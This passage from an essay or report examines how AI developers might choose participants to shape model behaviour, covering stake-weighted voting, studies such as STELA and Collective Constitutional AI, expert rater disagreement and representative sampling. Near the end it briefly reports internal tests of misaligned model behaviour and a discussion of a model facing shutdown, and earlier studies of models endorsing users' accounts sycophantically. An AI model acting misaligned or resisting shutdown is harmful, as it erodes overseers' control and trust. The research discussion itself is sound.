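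Angell and Huseby illustrate the idea with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. Angell and Huseby would instead give each person a weight equal to their share of the total stake, *s*:

weight of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

If the most affected person's stake in each proposal is larger than the other two stakes combined, all three proposals pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

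Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let I(x) stand for how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that counts a gain for more if it goes to someone who is badly off. When the group chooses between x and y, each person's vote has this weight:

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If people vote for whichever option is better for them, x wins when its votes have more total weight than y's. This happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everybody is larger than the sum of f(I(y)). The vote therefore picks the option that does more good overall, giving extra importance to the worse off.

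Suppose a developer holds a vote on whether its model should, by default, write messages in a real person's name. A million users would find the feature slightly convenient, a stake of 1 each, and 10,000 people would become victims of fraud, a stake of 200 each. If all votes count equally, the users win by 100 to 1. If votes are weighted by stake, the victims win by 2 million to 1 million. But if each victim's stake is only 50, the users win the weighted vote too. The outcome depends on how the stakes are estimated, and a developer that could estimate them well would have little need for a vote.

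Before any fraud takes place, nobody knows who the 10,000 victims will be. A developer can only estimate the risk, which is broadly similar for most adults. The same is true of patients, since almost anyone may end up in hospital. In both cases, weighting people's influence by their stake comes close to giving each person one vote, so a developer has little reason to prefer particular participants to a cross-section of the public. Weighting makes more difference for the illustrator and the speaker of the neglected language, who can already show that they have more at stake than most people. It is unmanageable for people not yet born, because their combined stake might outweigh that of everyone alive, and someone alive would have to cast their votes.

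Angell and Huseby acknowledge that an official body might find the necessary data very difficult to collect, and that collecting it might intrude on people's privacy. They also consider the worry that rich people would gain votes through their investments. They answer that having a large sum of money at stake does not necessarily give someone a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. An AI developer would face a commercial version of this worry, since a start-up whose only product depends on one of the model's defaults can truthfully say that its survival is at stake.

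Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have suggested giving everyone the same total voting power, to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reject this as an ideal, because it equalises power for its own sake instead of giving people control over their own lives, but they grant that it might be easier to run. The scheme would suit a consultation on a model. A developer could give each participant 100 points to divide among 20 defaults, and the illustrator would presumably put most of hers on the one about imitating artists. The developer would still have to decide who gets points.

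### Being subject to a decision

The all-subjected principle narrows the group from the start by giving a say only to people who are subject to a decision. Valentini says that being "subject" to someone can mean being coerced by their threats of sanctions or being given commands that claim authority. Either meaning would give the developer a more manageable list, mainly of users and product builders, since a model refuses their requests.

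It is doubtful whether a model coerces anyone. Steingrüber and Baum list four conditions for coercion to justify a democratic approach over an expert one: the values built into a model can coerce its users, that coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and experts couldn't prevent the problem in some other way. A model that declines to write something does not threaten a penalty, and the user can usually try a competitor. Coercion is more plausible if people have to go through one company's model to get something they can't do without, such as welfare payments. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, and safeguards against AI monopolies.

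The larger problem is that the principle leaves out all five examples. The patient, the impersonated person and the illustrator give the model no instructions and receive no orders from it. The speaker of the neglected language gets poor service but no commands, and people not yet born are not subject to anything. Goodin describes the same gap in fishing, where a national quota binds only the country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes.

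Valentini objects to the principle because people may sometimes be subjected to a decision without having a say in it. You may have the police keep an intruder out of your home without consulting the intruder, and a teacher may set an exam without a class vote. She also argues that the principle covers more people than it appears to. As an Italian living in Europe, she is subject to the American law against stealing on American soil, even if she is very unlikely ever to break it. By that reasoning, a developer's usage policy applies to anyone who might open an account, so the list of participants again includes most of the world.

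### Putting the people most at risk first

A developer could also begin with the people a model is most likely to harm, instead of trying to rank everybody. This doesn't require measuring anyone's stake exactly. The people most likely to be harmed are often the least able to protect themselves. Fung and Gray cite Thomas Christiano's point, which goes back to Marx, that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power because its alternatives are worse.

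Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach at Google DeepMind in *STELA*. They recruited 44 people in the United States from four groups with a history of marginalisation: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian participants, 11 African Americans and 9 Latino participants. Specialists in online abuse first listed the kinds of harmful speech each group faces. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes, and picked those that seemed neither harmless nor plainly toxic. Participants rated the chatbot's replies for appropriateness and discussed them in eight 90-minute focus groups.

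In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that someone with five years in industry no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell and referred the user to somebody who could. Two of the researchers turned such comments into a list of 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful.

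Bergman and colleagues sorted these rules into ten categories and compared them with rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude (57 rules), DeepMind's Sparrow (23) and Meta's Llama 2 (11). A rule could belong to more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all category labels in each set.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
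| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Considerate | 12.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Humble (avoids unfounded assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest about itself | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Formal | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Deferential to humanity | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

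Participants wanted even-handed, well-sourced answers, free of assumptions about who they were. The developers had written far more rules against causing harm. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose accounts of their own lives are often dismissed may especially want a chatbot not to dismiss them too.

The study can't show that, because it included no comparison group. A panel of white men might also have asked for impartiality and links to sources. The low share of rules on harm is weak evidence that marginalised people care less about it, because participants saw ambiguous replies about their own communities and the researchers had deliberately left out the worst material. Few participants had any reason to propose a rule about weapons or self-harm, whereas the developers were writing rules for every use.

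The four groups also differed, though by small numbers. Considerateness accounted for 4 of the 21 labels on the women's rules and none of the 21 on the Latino participants' rules. Helpfulness accounted for 8 of the 30 labels for Southeast Asian participants and 2 of the 21 for women. A few more comments in one session could have changed how the groups ranked. Some individual rules are more convincing evidence for selecting people this way than these counts are. Latino participants asked the chatbot not to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants asked it not to infer race from skin colour. Few respondents to a general survey would have had reason to think of either rule.

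Nobody trained a model on the 38 rules, so it is unknown whether they would reduce harm. Bergman and colleagues also found that some of what participants wanted was in tension with expert advice on legal and human-rights standards, and they think deferring to experts may sometimes be necessary. Angell and Huseby raise a related objection to giving worse-off people extra votes, which is that disadvantaged voters may support policies that leave them worse off. Whoever hands out the extra votes has also already assumed an answer to what justice requires, which is among the questions people should settle together.

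Using this criterion also requires deciding which risks count. STELA's groups are demographic, but people in all of them face the risk of a missing allergy or a fraudulent message. STELA would have included an illustrator only by coincidence. The criterion probably best suits speakers of a badly served language, since they are identifiable, reachable and already worse off. STELA required fluent English, which was practical for a pilot study in the United States but excluded people whom chatbots serve particularly badly.

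### People who help to build a model without agreeing to

Unlike the other four, the illustrator contributed to the model. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) studied people in roughly her position, defining secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The definition covers Reddit moderators, Wikipedia editors and anyone whose writing ends up in a training set. It excludes the impersonated person, who was harmed by a model but may have done nothing to shape it.

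The researchers interviewed 12 people, three each from AI research, development, activism and data work. They judged participation by a simplified version of Arnstein's ladder with three rungs: being informed, being able to consent, and being able to shape what happens. Several interviewees had not reached the bottom rung. One had worked as a paid content moderator without realising that she was helping to train an AI system. The company had shown her samples before she started, but she ended up reviewing videos of a war in her home country. Another had labelled images for small payments until a batch of photographs of border crossings made her wonder what they were for.

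Information alone did not help much. A volunteer moderator who called herself "a reluctant participant" knew that companies were training language models on her community's posts, but she could only accept this or leave a community she cared about. By contrast, a mental-health clinician who annotated therapy sessions for a company knew the purpose, approved of it, and could turn down any session she found too distressing.

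These findings all come from a small sample recruited through academic chat groups, activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums. Such people are more likely than most to know about training data and to object to it, so the interviews can't show how common reluctance is. The reluctant contributors who were interviewed mainly wanted control over their own work. A developer could meet that demand by letting them opt in or out, without consulting them on how the model answers questions about tobacco.

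Either would be hard to do at scale. One researcher in the study said that nobody could obtain individual consent from everyone in a large dataset unless the platforms built the means for it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that contributors often do not recognise their contributions, which also makes them hard to recruit for a consultation. Someone who answered a stranger's question about boilers in 2011 probably has no idea that they contributed, though an illustrator with an online portfolio can guess.

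### What affected people can do with one bounded decision

The criterion works much better when the decision is narrow. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The researchers had trained the model on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 features such as savings, age, job and whether the applicant had a telephone. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first explained fairness in their own words. The researchers then introduced eight existing fairness measures and a tool for adapting them or building new ones, and participants could immediately see how the model scored.

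The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used an existing measure as it stood, 8 combined several, 6 were new measures of outcomes, and 18 were rules about how the model should reach its decisions, for example that it must not use gender at all. One participant was concerned about people in unskilled jobs, and specified that creditworthy applicants should have the same chance of a good rating whatever their work:

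P(rated good | good risk, unskilled job) = P(rated good | good risk, other job)

Specialists usually test such models for bias by gender, age or foreign-worker status. Of the 15 criteria in which participants used an existing measure unchanged, only 2 concerned a legally protected feature, one age and one gender. The other 13 applied to features such as a person's job. Participants also included gender in several of their other criteria, but they looked for unfairness in more places than specialists do. For example, one participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, while the usual test covers only the young.

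Some criteria would not work as the participants hoped. More than half of the 18 rules about the decision process banned certain features, but a model can often reconstruct a banned feature from others, as when foreign-worker status partly reveals race. The participants were also stand-ins for the people such a model would affect. The researchers recruited them through a university's notices and social media, and although 12 had taken out loans before, no lender was going to use this model on them. The researchers also explained the existing measures before participants built their own, which may have influenced what they built.

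Even so, in an hour and a half these participants turned a vague sense of unfairness into a test that a lender could run. They could do this because the model made one kind of decision from 20 known features. A hospital that wanted to summarise its notes with AI could hold similar sessions with its patients, asking which omissions would be dangerous and how many errors they would tolerate. The developer of the underlying model could not ask those questions for every hospital, let alone every other use, but it could make the model easy for hospitals to test and correct.

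## Selecting people for what they know

A developer that chooses participants for what they know would want a pharmacist in a session on a hospital's AI summaries, whether or not the model affects her. The hospital's patients could say which omissions worried them, but they might not think to mention a drug that reacts badly with grapefruit, as a pharmacist would.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a user writes that his whole family has turned against him. The model could comfort him and agree, comfort him and suggest another way of seeing the quarrel, or give him a helpline number. A developer that wanted advice on which response to make the default could ask people with technical, professional, moral or first-hand knowledge, and each group would answer a different question.

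Technical knowledge helps people predict what will happen. An engineer can predict, at least roughly, whether training the model to question this user's account will also make it argue with people who report real abuse. The prediction may be wrong, because developers often learn what training has done only by testing the result, but people outside the field are unlikely to make a better one.

Doctors, lawyers and teachers know what works in their professions. A psychiatrist has seen what happens when relatives go along with a patient's false belief, and a lawyer knows what a company must do when it learns that a customer may be in danger. Licensing bodies certify much of this knowledge, so these people are fairly easy to find. But most of them learned it by working with people face to face, and some of it may not apply to a chatbot.

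Moral philosophers and religious scholars study what is right, such as whether the model should respect the user's wish to be left alone with his anger. They know the arguments and the standard replies, and religious traditions have centuries of recorded cases about honesty and loyalty. It is much less certain that their verdicts are better than other people's. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of the questions affected professional philosophers' judgements of moral dilemmas about as much as other people's. That is a reason to ask philosophers for arguments rather than intuitions.

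People with lived experience of a situation know what it is like. A former patient may know that, to someone in crisis at three in the morning, a list of helpline numbers reads like a way of ending the conversation. People with lived experience can also correct professionals on facts. In the United States in the late 1980s, AIDS activists pointed out that desperate patients in drug trials were sharing their pills, which spoiled the results. The activists eventually won seats on the committees that planned the trials. But each person knows only their own case first-hand, and someone else in the same crisis may have been glad of the helpline numbers.

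Lived experience overlaps with being affected by a model, but a person can have one without the other. For example, someone who recovered ten years ago may be an excellent adviser even if they never use a chatbot. A person whom a fraudster will impersonate next year has a lot at stake but no experience of being impersonated yet.

### What lay people miss

The argument for giving experts more say over a model is that some mistakes in its behaviour do great harm, a few could be fatal, and most people can't foresee which kinds of reply will lead to them. So the people who can should set the behaviour, or at least have more influence over it than others do. Plato similarly compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation.

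Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice when a model endorses a user's own account of what happened and who was to blame, which could do harm. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two raters with clinical training and 94 American adults then checked a selection of the replies for behaviours such as soothing the user, offering another view of the situation and endorsing the user's account. A reply can soothe and endorse at once, so its warmth can hide the endorsement.

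About three lay people judged each reply. Both clinical raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority caught 18 of them (60 per cent). Lay people also found the three styles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet across nearly 9,000 replies, those in the friend style contained more endorsement and fewer alternative views than those in the therapist style. If preference training used ratings like these, the two styles would score almost the same, so the training would do little to discourage endorsement.

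The study did not follow any users, so the harm is plausible but unproven. Endorsement may also be the right response to someone who really has been mistreated. The clinical raters agreed less about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, than about soothing, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the replies of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least harmful, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the two groups used different criteria. The physicians scored accuracy, completeness and possible harm, and the lay people scored clarity, trustworthiness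 and how easily they could act on the advice. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. A developer that asked only physicians would have missed this problem, which matters because patients gain little from a correct answer they can't follow.

Both studies support having clinicians help judge answers about health, but they provide less support for letting clinicians decide what purpose a good answer should serve.

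### From being right to being in charge

A clinician may be able to show that agreeing with the man who has fallen out with his family will prolong his distress, but clinical training isn't enough to decide whether the model should override his wish for sympathy. The tobacco default is similar. A doctor can say how many smokers die of lung cancer, but a founder could accept every figure and still object to being lectured.

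The philosopher David Estlund argues that even if an expert knows the right answer, it doesn't follow that anyone has to obey. He imagines people replying, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people who have to live under a decision may reject the expert's standing to make it, especially if they also dispute who counts as an expert.

Defenders of expertise can answer that the public could set the aims and leave experts to write rules that serve those aims. They can also point out that many disagreements about values are partly disagreements about facts. Someone who wants the model to comfort a user and someone who wants it to challenge him may both hope that he will get along better with his family in a month, so a good trial of the two approaches could settle much of their dispute. This seems right for many health questions, but it assumes that experts can keep their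 values out of their professional judgement, which they apparently can't do in psychiatry, at least.

### How far experts agree

Experts agree well when the question is narrow. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. One physician judged that it had in 45.3 per cent of the conversations and the other in 44.2 per cent, and the agreement between them was 0.936, measured by kappa.

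They agree less about whether an answer is good. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI were desirable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company puts their agreement at between 71 and 77 per cent. Some of that would happen by chance, which kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

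If each clinician called half the replies undesirable, they would agree half the time by chance, and OpenAI's figures would give a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. If each called 70 per cent undesirable, they would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa would fall to between 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI's announcement does not include the actual share.

HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical answers, has a much larger set of judgements. Physicians, usually two per case, decided whether an answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases. Who the physician was explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement was not due to a few harsh markers. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the case left out relevant information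 or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although most of it had no identifiable cause.

Three psychiatrists who rated AI models' replies disagreed for reasons that fuller descriptions would not remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), they rated 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute joint practice session. Reliability, measured as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 9 to 30 per cent depending on the scale. Anything below 40 per cent counts as poor.

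The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the model's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, reserving high marks for replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging their scores would give those replies about a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

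Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent outlook. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. But a developer that hired only people like the first would hear that most replies were acceptable, while one that hired only people like the third would hear that nearly all of them needed a disclaimer. In choosing its experts, the developer would also be choosing values, perhaps without noticing. Jafari and colleagues say the psychiatrists diverged most over suicide and self-harm, though the paper's own figures show that they diverged very slightly more over replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

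### How experts differ from the public

Experts also differ from the people they would decide for. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of a representative sample of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts found through the programmes of 21 conferences. The Pew Research Center ran both surveys between August and October 2024.

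| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
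| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

AI experts and the public disagree widely about what AI will do for people but have fairly similar views on how to govern it. A panel of experts might therefore recommend broadly the same rules as the public would, but be willing to accept more risk for benefits that most people do not expect. The surveys did not cover how a chatbot should answer particular requests, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

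The experts' optimism may come from knowing more, or from having careers that depend on AI. McClain and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but the divisions among the experts suggest that knowledge doesn't fully account for their views. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private business. That 21-point gap is far wider than the 4-point gap between experts and the public on the same question. A developer that asked experts whether companies can be trusted with AI would therefore get different answers depending on where those experts worked.

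An expert's background arguably does not matter to technical questions, such as what a training run will do. It does matter to questions like the one raised by the psychiatrist who thought that a reply might suit one culture and be completely wrong for another. A developer could recruit experts more widely, but only from the people already in a field. Pew received too few responses from Black and Hispanic experts to report their views separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk, of whom 68 per cent were men. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa.

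### Who chooses the experts

An AI company's managers usually can't judge whether someone is a good psychiatrist, so they rely on licences, publications, reputation and the opinions of other psychiatrists. These signs are fairly reliable in medicine but less so in ethics, where there is no licence and a scholar revered in one tradition may have no standing in another. Companies also have a reason to prefer advisers who will not make trouble. A developer could reduce both problems by letting professional or religious bodies nominate people, or by publishing its selection rule so that outsiders can check whether it followed the rule. Developers publish little about how they select advisers.

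In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described several months of dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the dialogues will inform Claude's constitution, as well as the values it trains Claude to hold and the behaviour it tests for. It says it does not want to align Claude with any single tradition. According to the Cosmos Institute, about fifteen Christian leaders, including the Notre Dame philosopher Meghan Sullivan, visited the company's San Francisco headquarters in late March. They discussed, among other things, whether a model threatened with shutdown is more like a tool going silent or a creature facing death.

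In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

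Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of this effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. A tool that returned neutral text would help separate the two. The announcement contains no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The scholars supplied an idea about what helps good character hold up under pressure. Anthropic could test that idea, but it has no comparable test for whether a rabbi or a humanist is right about what Claude should value.

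Anthropic published no rule for choosing the groups or the people who spoke for them. It says legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions will come next. Anthropic and OpenAI both attended a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that advocates of AI regulation and safety were sceptical.

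OpenAI relies more on clinicians. It has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them worked on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress during 2025. They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of real ones and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from different models, and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The comparison shows that ChatGPT moved closer to what clinicians want, but not how users fared. OpenAI named the professions involved but not how it chose the individuals.

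OpenAI was similarly brief about its advisory council, which it announced in October 2025. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists the fields the company sought, including psychology, psychiatry, human-computer interaction and healthy youth development, and says the company had already been consulting many of the members informally. It gives no procedure for choosing among qualified people. The council advises OpenAI, which remains responsible for the decisions.

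The council and OpenAI disagreed early on about a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The technology news site The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026. OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. The council may have had some influence, but OpenAI had another reason to wait, since its age checks were mistaking about 12 per cent of minors for adults. The council's role counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder, but the episode suggests that experts chosen by a company can still oppose its plans.

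The clearest published reason for choosing particular experts comes from a much smaller project. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that wanted a chatbot to answer questions from its articles. They chose editors because editors are responsible for the quality of what the encyclopedia publishes, and because a chatbot threatens their role most directly. Four senior editors attended each of two workshops, and the four at the first all helped to train new colleagues.

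Before the second workshop, each editor corrected three of the chatbot's answers to real users. The group drew up a list of principles from these corrections. The researchers then showed the group four answers they had deliberately written in the wrong style, including one full of emojis and one written in the voice of a schoolfriend. The editors reacted strongly, and in explaining why, they stated rules they had not managed to put into words before. The final standard had five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and twelve rules, such as opening with a summary and never addressing the reader directly. The researchers rebuilt the chatbot's answers around this standard, replacing the chatty format with an impersonal one.

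The editors knew what a good answer should do, because the encyclopedia has one purpose and a house style. The developer of a general-purpose model could use the same method of showing experts bad answers, but editors at a tabloid or a children's publisher would produce different rules, and the developer would have no house style for choosing between them. Even at the encyclopedia, the editors' standard was not final, because management owns the project and can overrule them. Management cares more than the editors do about reaching young and less educated readers, and no readers took part in either workshop.

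## Selecting people to mirror a population

The Nordic encyclopedia could have involved readers by recruiting a representative sample of them. A representative sample matches a named population on chosen characteristics, typically age, sex and region. If 18 per cent of a country's adults live in the north, about 18 per cent of the sample do too. A developer that consults such a sample relies on it resembling the rest of the population.

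Selecting people to mirror a population spares the developer from measuring anyone's stake or judging who is a good psychiatrist. There is also an argument from fairness, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He thinks that people who align AI should look for principles widely held to be fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it in. Someone who dislikes a principle may still accept it if the procedure used to choose it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Letting everyone in the sample propose rules and giving each person an equal vote is one attempt at such a procedure.

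### Representative of whom

Calling a sample representative means little until somebody names the population. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model should write the tobacco company's business plan without comment. In one country, 70 per cent of adults say yes, and everywhere else 40 per cent do. The country has 5 per cent of the world's adults but 20 per cent of the model's users, and users think the same way as their neighbours. If *w* is the country's share of the population that the developer samples, then

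support = 70w + 40(1 − w)

| Population | Share living in the country | Support for the plain plan |
|---|---|---|
| The country's adults | 100% | 70% |
| Current users | 20% | 46% |
| The world's adults | 5% | 41.5% |

The plain plan wins easily among the country's adults but loses among users and among the world's adults, even though each person's preference stays the same. It has a majority only if more than a third of the population comes from the country.

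There is a reasonable case for sampling the adults of one country, the model's users, or the world's adults. The adults of one country share laws and a government that can act on their wishes, and a survey firm can reach them cheaply. Users live with the model's defaults every day, but a sample of them leaves out anyone who gave up on the model because it handled their language badly. A developer that listened only to users could keep neglecting that language without hearing a complaint. The world's adults fit best with OpenAI's stated goal of benefiting humanity. A random sample of 1,000 of them would include well over 300 people from China and India and almost certainly nobody from Iceland.

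Statistics can't settle which population has the best claim, though a developer could publish the result for each. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also suggests that the company might one day define several defaults to reflect different value systems. Separate defaults could work for the tobacco plan, but they would help less with a rule on impersonating real people, because a fraudster in one country can target a family in another.

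### Frames, quotas and weights

Once a developer has named a population, it needs a sampling frame, the list or pool from which it can draw people. A poor frame can ruin even a very large survey. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* posted about ten million mock ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers. From more than two million replies, it predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, but he won 46 of the 48 states. Telephone and car owners were richer than the average voter, and Roosevelt's opponents seem to have been more willing to reply.

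The sampling frame today is often an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. To make their samples resemble the population more closely, survey firms set a quota for each category, such as women under 35, and turn away further applicants in that category once the quota is full.

Weighting makes a similar correction after the survey. Each person's answer counts according to this ratio:

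weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If people over 65 are 20 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of the sample, weighting counts each of their answers twice and each younger person's answer 0.89 times. If 30 per cent of the older people and 60 per cent of the younger ones want the plain tobacco plan, the raw figure is 57 per cent and the weighted figure is 54 per cent.

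The weighting works only if the older people on the panel think like the older people who never joined it. A 70-year-old who fills in online surveys for small payments is probably more at ease with chatbots than most people of that age, and counting that person's answers twice doesn't make them more typical of the age group.

A sample can match a population's demographics without matching its opinions, so a recruiter could try to match opinions directly. In a Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to be good for the country, so the recruiter could give 17 per cent of the places to people who share that view. This would prevent a panel full of enthusiasts. But the method requires good existing data on the opinions being matched, and the point of a consultation is to discover opinions that nobody has measured.

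### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment with American adults that is the best-documented attempt to write a model's rules this way. As far as Huang and colleagues know, it produced the first language model trained on principles that the public supplied.

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Race was not among the quotas because the company's tracking tools did not allow for it. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI by asking whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. An earlier pilot without this screen had produced poor data, even though the researchers had tried to explain the subject to participants.

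Anthropic (2023) assumed that screening participants for familiarity with AI would not bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and people who have never talked about AI may well have different hopes and fears about it. Anthropic called the sample "roughly representative", which seems fair for age and income but generous for familiarity with AI.

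Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. They normally required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, to cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

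The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant and garbled statements, which left 275. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model could not report anything. Some models can now send emails and fill in forms, so the same proposal would deserve to be considered on its merits today.

A statistical procedure sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 92 more than the stated sample.) The researchers scored each statement *s* by what they call group-aware consensus:

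GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Huang and colleagues chose this score to guard against a "tyranny of the majority", since a large group's support can't make up for a small group's opposition. If everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.50, although 82 per cent of all participants agree.

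The researchers chose the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not to reflect how much agreement a rule ought to have. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and is excluded, even though more than four in five participants want it. It might have become a rule if Anthropic's constitution had contained slightly more ideas.

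There are too few votes to support so fine a distinction. The 38,252 votes are spread over 275 statements, which gives about 140 per statement, and only about 50 of those would come from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a figure of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points. The score also depends on the number of groups. If two groups each show 90 per cent agreement, the score is 0.81, but with four such groups it falls to 0.66, so a statement with the same support would fail.

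### How the public's rules changed the model

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the participants mostly came up with their own rules. The participants' constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on answers that are easy to understand and suit people with disabilities. More than half of its rules described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

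The participants, a broad sample of Americans, asked for much the same impartiality as people in STELA, a Google DeepMind study. Members of four marginalised groups in that study gave impartiality far more weight than developers had. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developers had underrated a wish that many kinds of people share.

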